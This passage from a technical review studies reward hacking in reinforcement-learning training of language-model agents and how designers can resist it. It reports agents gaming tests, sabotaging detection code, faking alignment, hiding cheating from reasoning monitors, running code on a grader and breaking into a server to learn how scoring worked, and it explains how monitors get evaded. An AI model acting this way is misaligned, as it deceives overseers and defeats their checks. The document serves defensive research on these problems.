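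AIDE² also repaired a scoring script that failed completely whenever one test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but an agent that can change its own scoring could also make a change that only raises its score.

### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

Unlike AIDE², reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, so rewarding an exploit may teach the model more than how to repeat it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because those exploits could work on them.

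The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful goals. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. One explanation is that human writing associates cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating also strengthens the rest.

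Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures worked better:

- preventing the model from hacking in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

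The last of these, a line in the prompt permitting the model to cheat, did not stop the cheating. But it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, presumably because a model that cheats with permission does not learn that it is the kind of agent that breaks rules. The acceptance message in Vaid's teams also gave permission, and it made agents cheat more. The two results are compatible, because inoculation limits what a model learns from cheating without stopping the cheating.

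The study shows that hacking in realistic training tasks can produce serious misbehaviour. It can't show how often this happens in deployed models, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and picked vulnerable tasks. Studies with other designs had similar results. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, which found that training a model on harmless examples of reward hacking led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

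Models can also learn to hide reward hacking. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on that reward, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

### Learning to please the grader

Training can also teach a model to care about the grader's approval in general. The most direct evidence is the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. As training went on, the model's beliefs about its grader affected its behaviour more.

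This differs from the pattern in Anthropic's study. A model that seeks reward may behave perfectly when it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and become unreliable only when it expects the grader to reward something else.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues model mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their model predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose a training run reinforces successful behaviour 10,000 times. If the run uses a single environment, a habit that works only there could receive all 10,000 reinforcements. If the run covers 100 environments equally, a habit that works in only one of them can receive at most 100, while "work out what the grader rewards and do it" can still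 receive 10,000.

However, solving the task honestly also works in many environments. It earns a different reward from pleasing the grader only where the grader makes mistakes, so variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over doing good work. A few flawed environments in a large, varied collection therefore matter more than their number suggests. Variety was also one of the remedies in Anthropic's study, but this was variety in safety training, which rewarded good behaviour in more kinds of situation.

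Neither study establishes how common reward-seeking is in deployed models. Van der Weij and colleagues made a theoretical prediction, and Højmark and colleagues tested specially altered copies of an older model. Low cheating rates on Gray Swan's tests don't settle the question either, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on them if it expected its grader to punish cheating.

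## Making a reward hard to exploit

A designer can block the ways an agent can get an undeserved score, or make them earn less reward than honest work. Every measure has a drawback, such as more computing time, more expert checking or a lower chance of finding something unexpected.

### Hidden tests and trusted checks

Hidden tests make a working program harder to fake. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the compiler that looked up stored answers passed none of the hidden tests, so a reward based on them would have been zero.

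A hidden test is no longer held out, however, once it determines the reward. If the right answer to a hidden case is "yes", an agent that guesses randomly between "yes" and "no" will be right half the time. Training reinforces the correct guesses, so the agent memorises the answer without ever seeing the test. A designer therefore needs fresh cases for the reward and a separate set that never affects it.

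*CANN Bench* (2026), a test of kernel-writing agents, can refresh its inputs for this reason. But fresh inputs don't help if they all share the same quirk. *Omokage* (2026) describes a task to find the shortest routes through random networks. The networks contained so many zero-length links that every distance was zero, and four models used this to run 24 to 78 times faster than the supposed limit. Replacing the random numbers with measured internet delays ended the exploit. Even good tests miss a lot. A further investigation reproduced 56 bugs among 67 solutions that had passed the benchmark's checks.

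Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so it helps to know how few are enough. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic with a proxy reward that came to favour copying a suggested answer, although the suggestion was right only 30% of the time. The model's accuracy peaked at 82% and then fell to 32%.

| Reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy only | 31.8% |
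| Proxy, with true scores swapped in for 5% of answers | 32.0% |
| True scores for 5% of answers, proxy ignored | 97.5% |
| Proxy, corrected using true scores for 5% of answers | 98.1% |
| True scores for every answer | 98.2% |

Replacing the proxy's score with the true score on 5% of answers failed because the proxy still rewarded copying on the other 95%. Corrections this rare need more weight. If the proxy gives 1 to an answer that deserves 0, and one answer in 20 is checked, each check should subtract 20 so that the average reward is 0. But the corrected proxy needed another 4,096 true scores to set up, and ignoring the proxy worked almost as well without them. This suggests that replicating one in 20 of a research agent's results may be more useful than having a judge score them all. The right fraction could be far higher, because research is much harder to learn from a few reliable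 scores than arithmetic is.

### An evaluator the agent cannot write to

An agent that can change its own score can get a high one without doing the task. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that, in an early version of one set of tasks, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run code on the machine that graded it. The basic protection is to run the evaluator somewhere the agent can't reach and to score only evidence the agent can't alter.

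*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this to the whole record of an agent's work. A separate program signs every command and network request before it takes effect, so later tampering can be detected. After the attempt, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the system, without reading the agent's own account of its work.

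In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent has to replace a leaked password without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching everything for the leaked password. A test of only the final state would have missed these violations. Adding a paragraph that restated the rule reduced the number to 0 of 24.

*OPAL* (2026) compares enforced rules, advisory rules and no rules for agents that try to make libraries of Lean proofs faster to check. One agent replaced a proof with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which takes almost no time to check. With every rule enforced, 26 of 30 runs produced genuine improvements. When the rules were only advice, 25 did, though the typical gain was smaller. With no rules, 14 did, and another 13 produced improvements that the rules would have forbidden.

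Clear instructions worked well in both studies, but Ghosh tested models that had already been trained. Reinforcement learning could gradually make an agent less obedient by rewarding attempts that ignored the instructions, a weakness that enforcement doesn't have.

### An engineering case

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for research agents to store and reuse what they learn. Part of the work involved GPU kernels, and the researchers matched their safeguards to known exploits.

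| Exploit | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Picking up correct answers left in the graphics processor's memory | Keep that memory in use until checking ends |
| Calling the standard routine, altering the timer or hiding work in the background | Inspect the code before running it and reject offenders |
| Lowering numerical precision or slowing down the reference program | Restore the settings before timing and reject kernels that change them |
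| Returning zeros where the right answer is always zero | Leave out the three problems where this works |

The code inspection is a validity gate, so a kernel that fails it can never become the best attempt. The prompt also lists the rules, but Tam and colleagues don't rely on the agent following them.

The study also left out eight problems in which algebra removes most of the calculation. For example, if a program multiplies two large matrices and then adds up each row of the result, it can add up each row of the second matrix first and do a much smaller multiplication. Leaving these problems out makes timings easier to compare, but such simplifications are legitimate, and the study's rules allow them when they are exact. A designer who wanted discoveries would keep those problems. The experiments varied the agents' memory and kept the safeguards fixed, so they can't show how much cheating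 the safeguards prevented.

### Hidden and changing rubrics

Faraday has no access to the rubric for its task, so it can't write its report by going through the criteria one by one. But as with hidden tests, it can gradually learn through training what kinds of reports the judge scores highly.

Changing the rubric might slow exploitation. *RAR^2* (2026) cites one such proposal, called rubric dropout. Suppose the judge picks five of ten equally weighted criteria at random each time. A trick that satisfies one criterion then counts only half the time, but twice as much when it does. Its average reward is unchanged, so any benefit must come from making the trick harder to learn.

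Keeping a rubric secret also gives an agent a reason to look for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they searched for passwords largely to find out how the scorer worked, according to *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026). They expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method, but OpenAI's grader did not. Developers who hide a rubric therefore still need to isolate the evaluator.

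### Bounded rewards

Capping the reward limits how much one exploit can distort training. Suppose four kernels score 0, 1, 1.05 and 100, where 0 is a failure, 1.05 is a new record and 100 is a fake. GRPO gives the fake an advantage of +1.73 and the record −0.57, almost as low as the failure's −0.59. With a cap of 2, the fake gets +1.40 and the record +0.05.

With the cap, training no longer penalizes the record, but the fake still gets the largest advantage. A cap of 1 would give both the same reward, but it would also remove the incentive to break records. The cap makes no difference if the fake is the only attempt that scores above zero, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

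*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves a related result about choosing the best of many answers. As the number of answers grows, the winner increasingly owes its place to the judge's mistakes, and the average overestimate of its quality rises without limit. Adding random noise to the choice keeps that overestimate from growing past

σ_r² / σ

where σ_r is the typical size of the judge's errors and σ is the size of the noise. If the errors are about 1 point and the noise about 2, the limit is half a point. The price is that noise also makes the program pass over some answers that really are better.

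### Disagreement between judges

With several judges, a designer can lower the reward when they disagree:

R = average score − k × standard deviation

Suppose three judges give one report 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. Both average 0.7, but with k = 1 the first report gets a reward of 0.42 and the second gets 0.66. If the first report had fooled two of the judges, the third judge's low score would have reduced its reward.

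Combining judges helps only when they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each catch 80% of cheats will together catch 96% if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to evade a monitor that read its code, and another that read both its code and its reasoning. When the researchers used the two together, the model's reasoning no longer helped it escape detection. However, models trained against one detector have sometimes evaded others not used in training.

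A simpler precaution is to tell each judge what to ignore. The prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tells the judge to look at what a response does and not to trust the agent's explanation of it.

Lowering a reward when judges disagree can penalize the most original ideas in research and creative work, because good judges often disagree about them. Sending those cases to a person would be safer than lowering the reward automatically.

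### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the policy π for making an output o more likely than it was under the starting model π₀:

R − β log [π(o) / π₀(o)]

The best policy under this reward is proportional to π₀(o) × exp(R(o)/β). Suppose an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting model would use the exploit once in a million attempts. The best policy then uses the exploit 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. The same formula applies to good new ideas, so a penalty strong enough to suppress unlikely exploits also suppresses unlikely discoveries.

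In the arithmetic experiment, making the penalty ten times larger resulted in a final accuracy of 80% instead of 32%. But accuracy was still falling from its peak, and the model copied the suggestion 42% of the time.

Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs also suggests that a strong KL penalty helps. The runs trained coding models on a visible test while a detector looked for deception. In 33 of them, the detector's scores looked clean, but the model's pass rate was more than 10 percentage points lower on the full set of tests than on the visible one. All 33 used a weak KL penalty (β of 0.01 or less).

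### Rewarding an overseer's forecast

Some exploits need several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the reason to set them up. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits each action only with

immediate reward + approval

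where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers promising.

In Google DeepMind's main experiment with MONA, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write valid tests that all had the same answer. For a program that recognises prime numbers, it could test only 2, 3 and 5 and write a program that always returns "yes". Under MONA, the model earned no extra reward for writing an easy test when its program later passed. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained with MONA scored lower than ordinarily trained agents on the tests they had written, but higher on good held-out tests.

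Farquhar and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other artificial settings. In one, an agent assessing loans hid an applicant's nationality in its notes to get past a monitor. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world blocked a camera so it could score twice.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as flattering a judge. Its main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder. Silver and Sutton object for this reason to "human prejudgement", which MONA relies on by design. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems, where they think the dangers are too small to justify the loss. The loss would be especially large for an agent meant to make discoveries.

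### When a penalty deters cheating

Suppose a cheat passes with probability s, honest work succeeds with probability h, and a monitor catches the cheat with probability d. A caught cheat loses its reward and also pays a fine F. Honest work then pays more on average if

d > (s − h) / (s + F)

The table gives the detection rate needed when a cheat passes 95% of the time.

| Honest success rate | Reward withheld only | Fine of 1 | Fine of 10 |
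|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 28% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 46% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 49% | 9% |

Withholding the reward when cheating is caught works on tasks the agent can often do honestly, but on hard research problems it works only if almost all cheating is caught. The events of July 2026 match this: OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and Hochberg notes that those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The worst punishment the agents expected was losing credit for a task, so cheating was never worse for them than stopping, as Gans and Holden point out.

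Fines look much better in the table, but they don't always have their full effect in training. Suppose a group contains one honest success, two honest failures and one caught cheat. Raising the fine from 1 to 10 changes the cheat's GRPO advantage only from −1.41 to −1.72. It also lowers the success from +1.41 to +0.72 and raises each failure from 0 to +0.50, so the agent learns less about doing the task well. *TAP* (2026) adds that a larger fine has no effect on groups in which no attempt is fined. When the researchers multiplied negative rewards by four or eight, most attempts in risky situations still ended in a violation.

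A penalty must be large enough that a caught cheat scores below an honest failure. In *hacktrace* (2026), cheating made up 82–91% of passing attempts in the main experiments without a penalty, and still made up 30–39% after 120 steps with a penalty of 1. In a larger model, a penalty of 10 with a detector based on the model's internal states reduced cheating from 96% of passes to 4%. When the same penalty was used with a detector based only on wording, the model mostly stopped writing comments that gave the cheating away, and cheating returned to 46% of passes.

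### Undetected violations

Kevin Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that this evasion is a basic fault of training on rewards. If breaking a rule still increases the reward after penalties, training teaches an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. More training then makes the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. Separate safety training may not help, because the agent can learn to obey only in situations that resemble that training.

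A numerical example supports the first part of this argument. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of open cheats and 10% of concealed ones, and honest work succeeds 40% of the time.

| Behaviour | Reward withheld only | Fine of 1 | Fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Open cheating | 0.38 | −0.22 | −5.62 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.86 | 0.76 | −0.15 |

A fine of 1 deters open cheating but leaves concealed cheating as the agent's best option. A fine of 10 deters both, but it requires a monitor that rarely flags honest attempts. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, honest work would average −0.12, and the agent would do best by giving up. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes settings in which penalising detectable cheats led models to cheat mostly in ways the detector missed.

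Gans and Holden offer the best reply. A court can't fine people more than they own, but a developer chooses the size of an AI agent's penalty. Rare audits can therefore deter every kind of agent if the evidence of cheating survives, the agent can't find out in advance which attempts will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the task's reward. For example, if one attempt in 20 is audited and audits always uncover cheating, a penalty of just over 18 deters cheating even on an impossible task. But if an agent can destroy the evidence and still have a net gain from cheating, no penalty or audit rate will deter every agent.

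The reply works best where isolation protects the evidence, as in Ghosh's signed records. It is weaker for written research, because an exaggerated claim can look like an honest mistake. GRPO also rescales rewards, which makes very large penalties hard to apply. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that cheating fell in several model families from July 2026, so more capable models don't inevitably cheat more.

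A designer can also reduce what the agent gains by cheating. Repairing the faulty test removes the reward whether or not a monitor notices the cheat. Another option is to reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Without a penalty for cheating, a reward of 0.5 for such a report lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating on an impossible task from 100% to 47%. The agent could then report every hard task as impossible, so someone has to check the reports. On a task the agent knows it can do, checking half the reports cuts the expected reward for a false one to 0.25, less than honest work earns at a 40% success rate. In Hochberg's simulations, agents often failed to learn to report unless the reward for reporting began before the penalty for cheating. OpenAI's expanded graders now reward models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

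### Penalising suspicious reasoning

A penalty can remove the evidence it depends on. This happened when Baker and colleagues at OpenAI based part of a model's reward on a monitor's verdict about its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by working honestly, but that often meant losing the task reward. It could also avoid the penalty, with almost no loss of reward, by no longer writing down its plan to cheat.

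Leaving the reasoning alone has a drawback too. Hochberg notes that early in training, the model trained on the monitor's verdicts was more capable than one trained without them. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept this loss, which they called a "monitorability tax", to keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI now leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt.

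The way training applies a penalty also affects whether a monitor keeps working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. When the monitor's verdict lowered the reward, cheating stayed rare and the monitor still detected nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses. When the researchers built the monitor's output directly into the formula that adjusts the weights, the monitor flagged none of those responses by the end of training. The direct method provides information about how to change the internal activity that the monitor reads, while a lower reward indicates only that an attempt was bad.

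### Judging whole attempts in hindsight

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging Faraday's whole attempts in hindsight reduces hacking, but they do not prove it. A judge that sees the whole attempt can connect steps that look harmless separately, such as writing easy tests and then a program that passes only those, so it should catch more hacks of this kind than a judge that looks at each step alone.

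The MONA experiments give a reason to doubt this suggestion. When the overseer's approval depended on later outcomes, multi-step exploits could return, even though the agent was trained to consider only its next reward. Judging in hindsight improves detection but also rewards an agent for preparing the evidence the judge will see. If it raised detection from 30% to 70%, for example, withholding the reward from detected cheats would deter cheating on a task the agent can complete honestly 40% of the time, but not on one it can complete honestly only 5% of the time. The suggestion is therefore plausible for exploits the judge can recognise but doubtful for others. A fair test would train matching agents with each kind of judge and count how often they used planted exploits.

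### Which measures have the best evidence

These measures are ranked by the strength of the experimental evidence that they reduce hacking. The ranking omits penalising suspicious reasoning because the evidence indicates that doing so over a long period makes cheating harder to see.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trusted checks on some results | Large effect in repeated training runs, but only on arithmetic with a small model |
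| 2 | Isolated evaluator and enforced rules | Large effect in one comparison of 30 runs per condition |
| 3 | Penalties with an accurate detector | Large effects in training on code; weak detectors failed |
| 4 | MONA | Consistent effect in three artificial settings |
| 5 | KL penalty | Slowed hacking in one experiment and went with less of it in another |
| 6 | Several judges or monitors | One experiment with two monitors |
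| 7 | Bounded rewards | Arithmetic and a proof about a related method |
| 8 | Hidden or changing rubrics | No direct test |

Isolation should still come first in practice, because an agent that can rewrite its own score can get round all the others.

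## Testing a reward before and during training

A designer can find many of a reward's faults before training starts, and most of the rest in a short trial run. The checks below go from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Write good, lazy and cheating attempts by hand and score them.
2. Let the untrained agent make many attempts, and read the ones with the highest reward.
3. Run a small training job, with a trusted measure that plays no part in the reward.
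4. Plot the reward against the trusted measure.
5. Stop according to a rule chosen in advance.
6. Repeat the checks when the model, the tasks or the reward changes.

Consider an agent that speeds up a program and earns

R = V × min(log₂(speed-up), 3) − 0.05 × GPU-hours

V is 1 if the new program's output is valid and 0 otherwise. Each doubling of speed is worth 1, up to an eightfold speedup, and each hour on a graphics processor reduces the reward by 0.05.

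### Scoring attempts written by hand

The last two columns of this table differ only in which tests set V.

| Attempt | Speed-up | GPU-hours | Reward, visible tests | Reward, held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the program unchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest doubling | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest fourfold gain | 4 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong program that stores the tested answers | 100 | almost 0 | about 3 | at most 0 |
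| Honest attempt that slows the program down | 0.5 | 2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Program that crashes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With visible tests alone, the fake earns twice as much as the best honest attempt. A held-out test removes that reward.

The table also shows a fault in the formula. A correct but slower program scores below one that crashes, so training would favour the crash. If any slowdown is scored as a speed-up of 1, only a small difference remains, which comes from the penalty for computing time.

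A designer can use the two honest speedups to check the time penalty. With a penalty of c per hour, the two-hour doubling scores 1 − 2c and the ten-hour fourfold gain scores 2 − 10c. These are equal at c = 0.125, and the doubling scores higher at any larger penalty. A designer who prefers the fourfold gain despite the extra time therefore needs a penalty below 0.125. Even at 0.05, a ten-hour search that either quadruples the speed or finds nothing must succeed more than 25% of the time to score better on average than leaving the program alone.

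Do-nothing attempts belong on the list because they often score surprisingly well. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. In one, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. Another environment multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid cases, so random guessing earned a quarter of the available score. One of the researchers' remedies is Youden's J:

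J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

Guessing at random and always giving the same answer both score zero on average.

Tests of a reward need good attempts as well as bad ones. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fed deliberately wrong answers to programs that check mathematics, code and commands to software tools. One existing checker rejected all 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not read any of them. A code checker with planted bugs accepted 55% of wrong programs. Refusing to count printed text as a result lowered this to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero. Stricter checking can also exclude legitimate formats. In mathematics, a stricter checker accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76% of the answers, while a more lenient one could read 90%.

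*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises such a list with a "selection error", the chance that the reward scores the worse of two attempts higher, with a tie counting as half. The first four attempts in the speed-up table form six pairs. With visible tests, the fake wrongly scores higher in all three of its pairs, so the selection error is 0.5, no better than chance. With the held-out test, the only possible fault is a tie between the fake and the unchanged program, so the error is at most 0.08.

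The researchers tested whether selection error predicts what happens in training, using a task with an exact true score. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out which facts mattered. One flawed reward, with a selection error of 0.21, checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect unnecessary ones. In training, the model cited more and more facts. The flawed reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, whereas training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. A reward for the decision alone had a selection error of 0.50. Nearly every attempt soon earned the maximum reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

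The audit predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The padding reward lowered the true score by 0.22 in the original experiments and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten reruns on other software and models. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference but could not account for it.

### Reading the best of many samples

Hand-written attempts include only the cheats a designer can think of. The untrained agent's attempts may include others, and selecting the ones with the highest reward approximates what training will reinforce.

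Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how well sampling answers before training predicts reward errors on short Python tasks, each with about three original tests and about 105 extra ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts closely predicted which tasks would later reward such answers (a rank correlation of 0.80). Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training selected existing errors rather than creating new ones. After 400 steps, models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on held-out tasks than models trained on the extra ones. The models were small and the tasks were short, and longer training might do more damage.

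Reviewing the highest-scoring outputs requires checking them against a correct solution, because an odd-looking answer may be right. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that pass a project's tests without fixing the bug. When the model had not seen the real fix, 31% of its successful "exploits" were the real fix.

In work on program speed, the highest-scoring programs may include some that shrink the task. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an agent that lowered the values of a task's parameters to make its code look faster. Other programs optimize only the easy parts. The agent in *Kevin* (2025) merged simple operations and left the slow ones unchanged. In the speed-up example, a 2% gain of this kind gets a reward of only 0.03, although GRPO would magnify it in a group where no other attempt worked.

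Taking more samples also shows what stronger optimisation would do. Suppose the untrained agent leaves the program unchanged in 60% of attempts, doubles its speed in 30%, quadruples it in 9% and submits the fake in 1%. The table shows the average result when we pick the attempt that scores highest with visible tests, counting the fake's true value as 0.

| Attempts sampled | Reward, visible tests | True value | Chance of picking the fake |
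|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.61 | 1.17 | 15% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 47% |
| 256 | 2.89 | 0.11 | 92% |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks at about 15 samples. A designer who looked at only four attempts per task would probably conclude that the reward worked.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies.

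They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the optimised policy and the original one. For the best of n samples,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 4.5 for 256. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, or about 148 samples, with a gain of 0.8, and the gain falls back to zero by d = 4.

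Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n sampling did for a similar result, so the distance d cannot be used to compare the two methods. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, which is a reason to doubt that it can replace a trusted measure.

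*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Later work asked how far a given amount of data allows a designer to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve, that

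gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a typical prompt. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons support a K of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 38%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew roughly as this square root predicts, although a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. The experiments picked or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

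The rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which true reward falls while the proxy still rises. However, a flawed proxy need not produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. This leaves the ranking correct, so more optimisation does no harm. With other errors, the true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A designer therefore has to measure the curve for each reward.

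### A small training run with a trusted measure

Sampling can't reveal everything training will do. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason before scoring beat other judges on validation tests, but their lead often shrank or reversed once policies were trained against them. The trial should also include tasks the agent can sometimes do honestly. In early experiments for *Kevin*, small models often copied the reference program because a copy was likely to be the only attempt that earned any reward. In the speed-up example, if a fake is the only one of 16 attempts to score above zero, its GRPO advantage is +3.87.

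The trusted measure for that example could compare the new program's output with the original's on thousands of fresh inputs, then time the whole application on a separate machine. This measure must not be part of the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training records cannot replace it. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but in one of them some of the accepted answers are wrong. Training produces the same prompts, answers, scores and weights in both, so it is impossible to distinguish the two worlds using only those records.

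Their analysis also shows how the reward can rise while the work gets worse. If the checker accepts a share p of attempts and a share q of the accepted attempts are wrong, the share of correct attempts is p(1 − q). If p rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 5% to 50%, the average reward rises by half, but correct attempts fall from 38% to 30%.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for models that answer medical and science questions. One judge scored the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies supplied the trusted measure. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge,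 that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even the panel was not enough, because it used the same rubric as the reward. When strong models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred those from the untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A trusted measure should therefore use a different judge and different criteria from the reward.

### When to stop and when to repeat

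A stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose a designer tests 400 attempts every 25 training steps and about half succeed. The standard error of each success rate is 2.5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two rates is 3.5, so a fall of less than 7 points could easily be luck. A reasonable rule would be to stop after three checks in a row at least 7 points below the best so far. The designer would then return to the best checkpoint and test it again on new cases, in case its high score was luck.

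A second limit could apply to the share of rewarded attempts that fail the trusted check. This would catch growing exploitation even while overall success was still rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Moya and colleagues' proof means that no such signal can be reliable in every case, but this one could help a designer decide when to use a panel.

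An audit can also go out of date, because a reward that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor. Using the same prompt and tests for both models, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could pass the tests with a wrong patch on 22% of 49 programming tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could do so on 58%.

A reward should also be tested again after each repair, because agents often find another exploit when one is blocked. After Zarov and colleagues removed solutions from the project history in one environment, agents downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers audited their run every one to three days and reconstructed what the agents had built in the three best sessions in each environment. They made 305 fixes, some of which corrected earlier safeguards that had blocked legitimate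 programs.

### Rewards written by models

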